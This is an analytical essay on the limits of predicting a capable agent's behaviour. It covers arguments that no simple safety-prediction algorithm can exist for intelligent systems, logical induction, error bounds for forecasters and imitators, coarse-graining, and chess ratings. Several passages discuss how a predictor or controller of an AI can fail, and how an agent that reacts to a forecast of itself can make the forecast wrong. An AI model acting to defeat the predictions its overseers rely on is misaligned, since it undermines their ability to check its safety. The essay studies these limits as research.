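Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want a stronger conclusion that applies to each highly intelligent system taken separately. They define a safety-prediction algorithm as a relatively simple procedure that predicts whether a system's behaviour will lead to results outside some target set, such as the set of outcomes in which nobody dies. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

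1. An intelligent system can never foresee with certainty what it will conclude from its own deliberation.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm worked for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent could run it on itself. It would then foresee with certainty how it will decide whenever the decision makes outcomes outside the target set more or less likely.
3. So there can be no such algorithm.

The argument for premise 2 rests on three further claims: the algorithm would predict the results of the relevant deliberation (2.1), a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism that is sufficiently simpler than itself (2.2), and a safety-prediction algorithm has to be simpler than the system whose safety it predicts (2.3).

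Premise 1 rests on intuition. They define predicting a deliberation as knowing its result before going through it, and they think the result depends on weighing the reasons, which no shortcut can replace. They allow that an outsider who knew someone's brain state in enough detail might predict what he will choose for dinner. But the prediction would take far more computation than the choice.

Diagonalisation can support premise 1 for some agents. An agent that consults a forecast of its own choice and then does the opposite will always make the forecast wrong. But an agent could also follow the forecast. If the algorithm outputs "pasta" and the agent therefore orders pasta, the forecast is correct and there is no contradiction.

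Even an agent that can't foresee its choice can sometimes be certain of a property of that choice. A chess program that only considers legal moves will choose a legal move, and anyone who has read the code can know this before the program runs. If the target set is the set of legal moves, the program has a working safety-prediction algorithm, although nobody has predicted which move it will choose. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a general intelligence will also deliberate about whether to stay inside the target set. That may be true of many systems, but they would need to show that it is true of every sufficiently intelligent one.

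Claim 2.2 assumes that the agent has what it needs to use the algorithm, which may include its own source code and enough time before it must act. The agent's designers could withhold the code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc, because nobody knows how to build an agent that learns flexibly but can't learn this one thing. It would indeed be hard to keep a capable agent from its own code forever, but if the agent finds the algorithm only after it has acted, the forecast of that action isn't affected.

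Claim 2.3 is weaker than it looks because "simpler" can mean several things. The agent can shorten its deliberation only with an algorithm that takes less computing time than the deliberation. A safety-prediction algorithm might instead have a short description but take much more computing time, as Hibbard's winning predictor does, or it might be a vast stored table with no intelligence. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider such a "stupid but complex" predictor and call it purely hypothetical. They also worry that a predictor as intelligent as the agent would need its own safety check, and so on without end. This worry is reasonable for a full copy of the agent, but less so for a table.

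The easiest reply is to drop the requirement of certainty. People make probabilistic predictions about their own deliberations all the time. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of someone who, before thinking about it, is fairly sure he won't have ice cream for dinner. They therefore concede that premise 1 is implausible if "with certainty" becomes "with high probability", and that their argument doesn't cover probabilistic forecasts. This is a very large concession, because nearly all practical forecasts are probabilistic.

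Alfonseca and colleagues argue that probability might still not be good enough, partly because the stakes are so high that a forecast should come with a provable margin of error. They know of no method that provides one for generally intelligent systems. It is fair to demand such a margin from anyone who claims that a system is safe, but that demand doesn't imply that prediction is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues also allow approximate checks, with an error rate that is never zero but can be as small as one likes.

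The other reason is a theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take to mean that whatever controls a system under random disturbances must have the same structure as the system. A good controller of an AI would then be as complex as the AI and need checking just as much. But the theorem cannot require a controller to be as complex as the system it controls, because a thermostat with only two states, on and off, can keep a room warm even though the air in the room has vastly more states.

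The self-prediction argument therefore doesn't rule out probabilistic prediction. But an agent that reacts to the forecast can still defeat a predictor that uses probabilities, because the diagonal construction applies to such predictors too. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't assume that the agent is trying to evade prediction, so their argument still allows for a modeller whose forecasts are good but imperfect.

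### Forecasting a computation before it finishes

Suppose a modeller has the complete source code of a program that trades shares. For each input, the program outputs "buy", "sell" or "hold". She knows the input but doesn't have time to run the program. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls her uncertainty about the output *logical*, because she could remove it by thinking for longer, without observing anything new. If she didn't know the input, her uncertainty would also be *empirical*.

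Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the program's output on today's input is in fact "sell". Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies "the output is sell", because it implies every mathematical truth. The modeller would therefore have to be as sure of the output as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The theory in effect assumes *logical omniscience*, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows.

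Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with a weaker one, which they explain by analogy with a stock market. Each mathematical statement is a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price for each share, and a price of 80 cents represents a probability of 80%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more and more statements. Traders buy and sell at these prices, and the time each trader takes to work out a strategy can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

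A trader *exploits* the market if her possible losses are limited but her possible gains are unlimited. Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once there is a proof, each new share brings her a sure profit of 50 cents, and she has risked only the money she spent before the proof. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can exploit its prices.

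Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run a logical inductor. For any single trader, they show how to find prices at which it gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gains never reach a dollar. They then combine all the traders into one, giving each a budget and including more of them every day. If the combined trader cannot exploit the prices, no individual trader can.

Suppose the modeller's trading program always outputs buy, sell or hold, but nobody can prove this in general. Let φₙ be the statement that it does so on the nth input. Each φₙ is quick to write down, but checking it means running the program, which may take an enormous number of days. Even so, the probability Pₙ(φₙ) that a logical inductor gives to φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n increases. For large n, the inductor is therefore confident that the output will be one of the three long before the computation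 finishes, and its lead can grow without limit if the program takes longer and longer on later inputs.

A logical inductor also learns frequencies. Suppose the output is "sell" on 30% of the inputs, and no efficient method can pick out inputs on which "sell" is more or less common. The inductor's probability that the output on the nth input is "sell" then approaches 30%. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of very distant decimal digits of π. If these are as hard to predict as they seem, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each digit being a 7.

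The inductor's forecasts are calibrated in the sense that if it repeatedly gives probabilities near 80% to statements in such a sequence, and the proportion of those statements that are true settles down, it settles at about 80%. But the proportion may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit makes a whole block true or false. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each statement, but after a long true block the forecasts look much too low. If the inductor can find out how earlier forecasts turned out before making the next one, there is a stronger guarantee that its average error goes to zero.

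Logical induction doesn't refute Legg's theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the market's version of the diagonal sequence, a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders profit by buying when the price is below 50 cents and by selling otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid a contradiction by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so a trader who buys at lower prices and sells at higher ones must do neither at some price in between. The price stays near 50 cents, so it forecasts the statement's truth no better than a coin toss.

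*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the result the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. The theorem guarantees that for any margin of error there is a day N after which the forecasts for φₙ stay within that margin, but it puts no limit on how large N might be. Before day N, the forecasts about the trading program could be arbitrarily bad, so a modeller who must decide this week whether to run the program gets no guarantee. The algorithm, which Garrabrant and colleagues themselves describe as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", finds its prices by brute-force search and cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision.

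## How much detail is lost when a simpler model stands in for the agent?

A modeller who cannot run the agent must use a simpler model of it. *Approximation error* is the gap between what that model predicts and what the agent does. Legg's bound does not measure this gap for a single agent.

Watching the agent for longer removes only part of the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, notes that such a reasoner cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the world because it is smaller than the world. The standard way to learn from evidence is to start with a list of hypotheses and rule out those that conflict with the observations. Many of the guarantees for this method assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. A beginner's list of theories about how Kasparov chooses his moves won't include the right one. After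 a thousand games she may have found the best theory on her list, but it will still get some of his moves wrong.

### From uncertainty to an error rate

Suppose the agent has M possible moves, and the modeller still has H bits of uncertainty about its choice after doing her best. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, and 3 bits is the uncertainty about which of eight equally likely moves the agent will play. Let e be the chance that her best single guess is wrong. *Fano's inequality* relates the two:

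H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether her guess is right. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the formula by imagining two questions. The first is whether the guess was right, and the answer removes h(e) bits of uncertainty. If the guess was wrong, the second question is which of the other M − 1 moves the agent played, and the answer removes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The answers together identify the move, so the uncertainty can't be greater than the sum.

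Suppose a chess position has 33 possible moves and the modeller has 3 bits of uncertainty left. Since h(e) is never more than 1, and log₂ 32 is 5, the inequality gives 3 ≤ 1 + 5e. Her error rate is therefore at least (3 − 1)/5 = 40%. Using the exact value of h(e) raises this bound only to 40.5%.

Her actual error rate may be much higher than the bound. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) works out when the bound is exact. The error rate must be the same whichever move she guesses, and all the other moves must be equally likely when she is wrong. With 3 bits of uncertainty and 33 possible moves, this happens when one move has a probability of 59.5% and the other 32 have about 1.3% each. If eight moves are equally likely and the rest are impossible, she also has 3 bits of uncertainty, but she will be wrong 87.5% of the time whichever of the eight she guesses.

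An average over many positions can also make the modeller look better than she is. Suppose she has 1 bit of uncertainty in half the positions and 5 bits in the other half. The average is still 3 bits, but her error rate is at least 10% in the easy positions and at least 92% in the hard ones, so it is at least about 51% overall.

The minimum error rate is much lower if the modeller may name several moves and is right whenever the agent plays one of them. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for this case. If the modeller may name four moves in the 33-move example, the minimum falls from 40% to about 14%.

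### Why a deterministic agent is still uncertain

A modeller who has a deterministic program's code but no time to run it has logical uncertainty about its move. Claude Shannon's information theory doesn't measure this kind of uncertainty. The code and the position determine the move, so the entropy H of the move is zero for anyone who has both, and Fano's inequality allows an error rate of zero.

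Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but a reader who cannot decrypt them cannot use that information.

Xu and colleagues therefore define uncertainty relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. Each predictor f reads the available evidence x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each outcome y. The observer's uncertainty is

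H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V.

This is the average surprise of the best predictor she can use. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to Shannon's. Removing predictors from V can never lower the uncertainty, because every predictor that remains was already available. When the agent is deterministic and the modeller has its code, her 3 bits of uncertainty come entirely from what she cannot store or compute.

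Fano's inequality still holds for this kind of uncertainty if the modeller can hedge her guesses. Suppose she names the agent's move with an error rate of e. She can turn this into a forecast by giving the named move a probability of 1 − e and sharing the rest equally among the other M − 1 moves. The average surprise of that forecast is exactly h(e) + e log₂(M − 1). Her uncertainty H_V is the average surprise of her best forecast, so it can't exceed this value.

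On this definition, computation can create information that the modeller can use. Suppose a chess engine finds that White has a forced mate in three. In Shannon's sense this adds no information, because it follows from the position and the rules. But a beginner who is told about the mate will look for forcing moves and predict White's play better. Xu and colleagues make the same point about decrypting a message.

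In practice, though, a larger set of predictors isn't always better. Xu and colleagues note that a very flexible set can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the sample. A modeller who has watched only ten games may predict the eleventh better with a crude rule than with an elaborate model of those ten.

An observer with limited computing power can be far more uncertain about the same data than one with unlimited power. One example is the output of a secure *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random key into a much longer string of bits. An observer with unlimited computing power needs to find only the key, so her uncertainty about the string is at most the key's length. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that for an observer with a realistic limit on computing time, the uncertainty is nearly the length of the whole string.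 If an agent used such a generator to choose between equally good moves, the modeller could do little better than guess, even though a short program with the key could reproduce every choice. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

### How errors build up over a sequence

If errors are independent, raising an onlooker's accuracy on each move from 90% to 99% raises her chance of predicting all 40 moves in a sequence correctly from about 1.5% to 67%. To have an even chance, she needs an accuracy of about 98.3% on each move.

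These figures apply to someone who writes down the whole sequence before the game. If she instead predicts each move after seeing the one before, 90% accuracy gives her 36 correct predictions out of 40 on average. She always predicts from the real position, so earlier mistakes don't affect later predictions. A model that predicts an agent "with 90% accuracy" could therefore be useful for forecasting the next step and nearly worthless for forecasting the whole sequence.

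A forecast made in advance can do even worse than these figures suggest if one error causes others. Suppose an agent either flips a lamp's switch or leaves it alone at each of 40 steps, and the modeller is wrong about this 10% of the time. If she sees the lamp after each step, she will be wrong about its state four times on average. If she has to work from her own previous forecast, a mistake leaves her wrong until a second mistake cancels it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a result by Kääriäinen that gives the expected number of wrong forecasts in such a case as

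T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2,

where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate per step. For the lamp this comes to 18 wrong forecasts out of 40, so she might almost as well toss a coin. Even if she is wrong about the switch only 1% of the time, she can expect 6.4 wrong forecasts instead of 0.4.

Ross and colleagues studied *imitation learning*, training a program to copy an expert's actions. An imitator acts on its own predictions, so a mistake can put it in situations the expert never met. For example, a program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver may drift towards the kerb, and the recordings won't contain examples of how to get back.

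Let ε be the imitator's error rate in the situations the expert meets, and suppose each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. An earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell shows that over T steps the imitator's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound holds because the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε, and after the first mistake the imitator may incur the maximum loss on each of up to T remaining steps. For 40 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 16 out of a possible 40. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound. Ross and colleagues note that the extra loss grows with the square of T in some problems, so no better bound holds in general.

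A chess player who plays her predictions of Deep Blue's moves is also an imitator. But she can lose the game only once, so her total loss is at most 1, however many mistakes she makes. The bound is then Tε, the expected number of wrong predictions per game, as in the copying argument.

Ross and colleagues reduce the imitator's errors with a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). They let the imitator act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each one. They then add the answers to the training data, retrain the imitator, and repeat. A steering program that drifts towards the kerb, for example, then gets examples of how to steer away from it.

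With enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the imitator's error rate in the situations it meets itself, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If the mistake is driving off a cliff, the expert can't recover, so u may be as large as T and the bound again grows with the square of T.

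The quadratic growth can be avoided even when the imitator can't ask questions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) score the imitator by the probability it gave to each of the expert's actions, instead of counting wrong guesses. They prove that if the expert follows a fixed, deterministic rule, the gap between the expert's total reward and the imitator's then grows at most in proportion to T, and does not grow with T if the total reward has a fixed limit. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

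But this guarantee requires the expert's own rule to be among the models the imitator can learn, which is usually not the case when the modeller is much weaker than the agent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this condition fails, for example when a small language model learns to copy a more powerful one. Let d be the distance between the best available model's sequences and the expert's, with zero meaning a perfect match. In some cases, standard training on one step at a time finds a model whose distance from the expert over T steps is on the order of Td. If d is 0.001, a forecast over 10 steps may still be good while one over 500 steps is poor, even though a good model for 500 steps was available.

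Rohatgi and colleagues show that the data contain enough information to keep the error from growing with the number of steps, T, but their method for doing so is computationally impractical. Any method that adds up a separate score for each step can multiply the error by a factor proportional to T. For one simple family of models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general. When there are only two possible actions per step, extra computing time can reduce the factor from T to about T/K, for any fixed K. So a modeller whose models are too simple has some unavoidable error, and more that she could avoid only with a great deal of computing power.

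### When the costly mistakes are the likely ones

An average error rate weights all mistakes equally. Suppose the modeller of a share-trading program bets on her predictions. On 90% of days nothing unusual happens, and she is wrong 5% of the time and loses $1,000 per mistake. On the other 10%, the program reacts to news she hasn't understood. She is then wrong 55% of the time and loses $20,000 per mistake, because prices move a lot.

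Her overall error rate is 10%, and the average cost of a mistake, if mistakes were equally likely on all days, would be $2,900. Multiplying the two suggests an expected loss of $290 a day. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.05 × $1,000 + 0.1 × 0.55 × $20,000 = $1,145, about four times as much. In general,

expected loss = average error rate × average cost + Cov(error rate, cost).

The covariance, written Cov, is positive when mistakes are more likely in situations where they have worse consequences. A capability gap tends to make it positive, because the modeller is most often wrong when the agent has noticed something she has missed.

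Her model can even do worse than no model in these cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of Xu and colleagues' measure that scores single predictions by comparing the surprise of a forecast that uses the evidence with that of one that ignores it. Suppose masters sacrifice a queen on 1% of their moves in some kind of position. An onlooker who studies the board may think the sacrifice is a blunder and give it a probability of only 0.1%. If the master then plays it, the onlooker's score is log₂(0.001/0.01), or about −3.3 bits. She would have done better using the table of past frequencies. Her average score over the whole game may still be positive, so this failure would not show in the average.

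The covariance can also be negative, for example if most of her mistakes come when the agent picks arbitrarily between equally good moves. Average accuracy then understates how useful her model is. There is no theorem about which effect is larger, so she has to look at the mistakes themselves.

If she knows what her mistakes cost, she can train her model to avoid the expensive ones. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) says that methods such as DAgger correct compounding errors but leave other problems, and it develops methods that account for the harm that follows each mistake. A model trained this way may predict fewer of the trading program's actions correctly and still lose less money.

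### Treating many states as one

A modeller can also simplify by treating many detailed states or actions as one, which is called *coarse-graining*. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody could predict where each will be a second from now. But an engineer can calculate the pressure from the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas, because pressure is an average over a huge number of collisions and the differences between individual molecules almost entirely cancel out. She gives up accuracy about the molecules for a much simpler model, which is the kind of trade-off the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes.

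In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for similar simplifications in rows of cells that, like Grassberger's, follow a fixed rule. Some of these rows are *computationally irreducible*, which means that no method finds their later states faster than computing every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced detailed patterns of cells with a coarser description and searched for a new rule that governs it.

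*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes the test the new rule must pass. Coarse-graining the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as applying the original rule and then coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld found new rules that pass this test for some irreducible systems, and some of the coarse versions were easy to predict. But a description can pass the test without being useful. If we put every possible state into a single group, we can predict the group perfectly, but we learn nothing about which state the system is in.

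Finzi and colleagues give an example of useful coarse-graining from Conway's Game of Life. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell, while one with less can learn to recognise and predict the objects that form on the grid, some of which travel across it in a regular way. In chaotic systems such as simplified weather models, an observer may be unable to predict the exact state far ahead but may still learn how often each kind of state occurs.

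For a *Markov chain*, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, there is an exact condition for grouping states without losing any accuracy about the groups. The chain is *lumpable* if, for every pair of groups A and B,

P(next state is in B | current state is x) is the same for every x in A.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates this condition from a textbook by Kemeny and Snell, who proved that it is necessary and sufficient. One of their examples is a model of the weather in the Land of Oz, in which rain and snow can be merged into "bad" weather.

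Suppose the trading program does one thing a day, with these probabilities:

| Today | Buys tomorrow | Sells tomorrow | Holds tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Sells | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Holds | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The modeller can merge "buys" and "sells" into a single state, "trades", because the program has a 30% chance of holding the next day after either one. Her smaller model has two states, "trades" and "holds". The program has a 70% chance of trading the day after a trade and a 50% chance the day after holding. The smaller model predicts whether the program will trade exactly as well as the full model does, but she can't use it to predict whether the program will buy or sell.

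The modeller's two-state model no longer works exactly if the first two rows change as follows. After buying, the program buys again with a probability of 80%, sells with 10% and holds with 10%. After selling, it buys with 10%, sells again with 40% and holds with 50%. The chance of holding now depends on whether the program last bought or sold, a detail the modeller discarded.

Without the distinction between buying and selling, the modeller would have to remember the whole run of trades since the program last held to make the best forecast, whereas the full model needs only the latest action. After the program has held and then traded once, it is equally likely to have bought or sold, so the chance that it holds next is 30%. After two trades in a row the chance is about 24%, and after three it is about 21%. The chance falls because a longer run of trades makes it more likely that the program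 has been buying, and it rarely holds after buying.

Exact grouping is unusual. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) notes that it is rare even for a fixed number of past steps to be enough to predict the next group. Finding a good grouping is also hard because, as *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes, the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the number of states. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. But a modeller can often accept a small error. If the program held with a probability of 29% after buying and 31% after selling, a model that used 30% for both would be off by one percentage point in each case.

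A capable agent can make coarse-graining less reliable because it searches for details that matter. Suppose an onlooker judges chess positions only by counting the pieces. Two positions with the same pieces look identical to her, but Kasparov may be able to force mate in one of them because the enemy king is a square further from safety. Kasparov is looking for such exceptions, whereas nothing in a gas searches for the unusual arrangement of molecules that would change the pressure. The onlooker can still use the piece count for most positions if she knows when to check the squares around the king. The general problem is how to keep models at several levels of description and move between them, which *Embedded Agency* lists as an open problem in its field.

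## Why can an outcome be easier to predict than the moves?

An outcome is a coarse description of what an agent does. "Kasparov wins" covers an enormous number of games. A capable agent makes many coarse descriptions unreliable because it looks for the details they leave out, but it makes the few that describe its goals much more reliable.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he is confident before the drive that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere in the city and had to make completely different turns.

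The airport forecast is unusual because it gives the end of the journey but none of the turns. Astronomers can predict where the planets will be by calculating forward step by step from their present positions. Some problems have a shortcut that skips the steps. If a coin shows heads and is turned over once a minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes, and the same rule gives its state at any minute before then. Yudkowsky doesn't even need to know where the journey starts. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

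Suppose the city is a grid, and the airport is ten blocks east and ten blocks north of the friend's house. Every shortest route has ten eastward blocks and ten northward blocks in some order, so the number of shortest routes is

C(20, 10) = 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

If the friend is equally likely to take any of the 184,756 routes, the passenger has log₂ 184,756 ≈ 17.5 bits of uncertainty about the route and none about the destination.

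Suppose a different driver tosses a coin at every junction to choose between east and north, and stops after 20 blocks. He has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely routes, so the passenger has 20 bits of uncertainty about his route, slightly more than about the friend's. Only 184,756 of these routes, or 17.6%, end at the airport, and the passenger has about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about where he will stop. The passenger can predict the friend's destination only because the friend is aiming for it.

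The friend can also get round obstacles. If roadworks close the junction in the middle of the grid, they block 63,504 of the shortest routes, about a third, and he takes one of the others. If the city were instead divided by a river with only one bridge, the passenger could be certain that he would take the bridge, but would miss the flight if it were closed. Having many possible routes therefore makes it easier to predict that he will arrive, though harder to predict which way he will go.

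One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that gravity isn't intelligent, yet everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though nobody can calculate its path. Another answered that if we knew the probabilities for every bounce, we could work out from them that the ball would reach the hole. Probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves wouldn't be enough to work out that he will win, because we also need to know that he is trying to. A third reader added that water under gravity never climbs a small rise to reach a longer drop on the other side. Giving up a queen to force checkmate is like climbing that rise.

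### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The claim about Kasparov's moves is surprising because a chess game consists only of moves. Arbital explains it with a thought experiment. Suppose a weak player gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make on every turn, and a second opponent, *RandomBlue*, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue will push a certain pawn, RandomBlue pushes it 30% of the time. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents in every position, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

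In the original version, in *Expected Creative Surprises*, the program draws its moves from Yudkowsky's guesses about what Kasparov would play. Yudkowsky expects the program to play far worse than he does himself, because he always plays the best move he can see, while the program plays that move only as often as he thinks Kasparov would.

RandomBlue's surprising moves also mean something different from Deep Blue's. Suppose Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen, and the weak player thinks there is only a 5% chance that the sacrifice is sound. She expects Deep Blue to play it 90% of the time if it is sound and 0.5% of the time if it isn't. Her forecast that Deep Blue will play it is therefore

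0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 5%,

and RandomBlue also plays it 5% of the time. If Deep Blue then sacrifices its queen, the probability that the sacrifice is sound rises to

0.05 × 0.90 / 0.04975 ≈ 90%.

If RandomBlue does the same, the probability stays at 5%, because its choice doesn't depend on whether the move is good. The same surprising move should raise our estimate of Deep Blue's chances and lower our estimate of RandomBlue's.

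Arbital explains the general reason using EU[y], Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning if it plays y. If Deep Blue plays an unexpected move z, then EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y, including the move the weak player expected. That move may be worse than she thought, but z also had to beat all the others, so z is probably much better than she thought. This inference is weaker when Deep Blue is already losing, since a desperate sacrifice may be the best of several bad moves.

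A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* noticed that a player who picks legal moves at random is also hard to predict move by move, though anyone who can play can be confident of beating him. His surprising moves make his opponent even more confident of winning. To predict the outcome, the forecaster therefore has to know which side the surprises tend to help.

### Why this requires a limited forecaster

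A forecaster who could work out all the consequences of her own beliefs couldn't expect different results from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Take her own way of playing as fixed, and let m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on be her opponent's moves. The probability of a whole game is then

P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × …

The opponent's chance of winning is the sum of this product over all the games the opponent wins. Her move forecasts are the same for both opponents, so the sum must be the same too. If she gives Deep Blue a 99% chance of winning and RandomBlue a 5% chance, at least one of these beliefs conflicts with her move forecasts.

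A logically omniscient player would notice the conflict and remove it. If she also had Deep Blue's code, she would give each of its moves a probability of 100%, and RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue. A real player can't add up all the possible games because there are far too many. She believes Deep Blue will win because of its past results and because she knows what it is trying to do. In Arbital's terms, her beliefs about the consequences of its actions are not fully contained in her probabilities for the actions.

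In the street grid, a passenger can do the equivalent calculation. A passenger with no map thinks east and north are equally likely at every junction, but a driver who followed those odds would be the coin-tosser, who usually misses the airport. A passenger who has a map and keeps count of the turns can do better. If the driver still has *a* blocks to go east and *b* to go north, the probability of turning east is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A driver who chooses at random with these odds always arrives, because the chance of turning in either direction falls to zero once no blocks remain that way. Unlike the passenger with no map, who lacks facts about the city, the chess player can see the whole board and knows all the rules, and lacks only the time to work out what follows from them.

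The difference between the two opponents should therefore shrink as the forecaster improves. Another reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* imagined a program that picks its moves from Kasparov's forecasts of his own play, and expected it to be extremely strong. If Kasparov had solved chess, the program would play as well as he did.

### Predicting results from ratings

Chess players routinely predict results without predicting any moves. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the expected score is

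E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 400-point lead gives 10/11, or about 91%, and an 800-point lead gives 100/101, or about 99%. If Kasparov's rating were 200 points higher than that of the grandmaster Mr. G, the formula would give him about 76 points from 100 games. An onlooker who makes identical guesses about the two men's moves can still use it.

The formula assumes that both players try to win, under conditions similar to those of the games that produced their ratings. It is also hard to check when the rating gap is very large. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimated his own rating at about 1100 and calculated that he had a 1 in 24,000 chance against Magnus Carlsen, the top player, at 2853, though he thought that realistically it would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. Against the chess program Stockfish 14,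 rated at an estimated 3549, the formula gives titotal an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games, which is too many to play as a test.

A larger skill gap also stops helping the stronger player once both players are good enough to avoid losing, as in tic-tac-toe. In the LessWrong discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, one reader thought chess is probably also a draw with perfect play, and reported that some people believe the best programs are already close to being able to draw against a perfect player.

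We can also predict the result much more confidently when a strong program plays people than when it plays another strong program. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a match of 1,200 games between AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, and Stockfish. AlphaZero was much stronger but still lost 24 of the games. Yet the writer would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters working together before they won one.

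The stronger player doesn't have to be right about every position. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a LessWrong post, describes positions that Stockfish evaluates as winning because it has more pieces, although they are draws. The neural-network program Leela Chess Zero does no better on them. Stockfish still easily beats any human, presumably because such positions are rare and it has many other ways to win.

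### When the stronger side starts with less

In an *odds game*, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Such games show how far capability can make up for a lack of resources.

The Effective Altruism Forum post used ratings to predict how AlphaZero would do without its queen. It put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and, following grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate, the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. Losing the queen should then reduce AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it. titotal's experiment seemed to support this kind of calculation, because Stockfish without its queen couldn't reliably beat even him.

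But Stockfish was a poor choice for the experiment. As readers pointed out in the LessWrong discussion, it chooses moves assuming that its opponent will reply perfectly. When it is a queen down, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so it doesn't favour moves that would confuse a beginner. One reader complained that he couldn't practise winning endgames against Stockfish because it often moves its king far away to delay checkmate as long as possible, and the king then can't help with the defence.

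LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the chess engine Leela, learned to play without a queen by training against a model of strong human players. A player rated about 2100 on the chess website Lichess had beaten Stockfish 16 at his first attempt when it played without a rook. LeelaQueenOdds beat him decisively without a queen.

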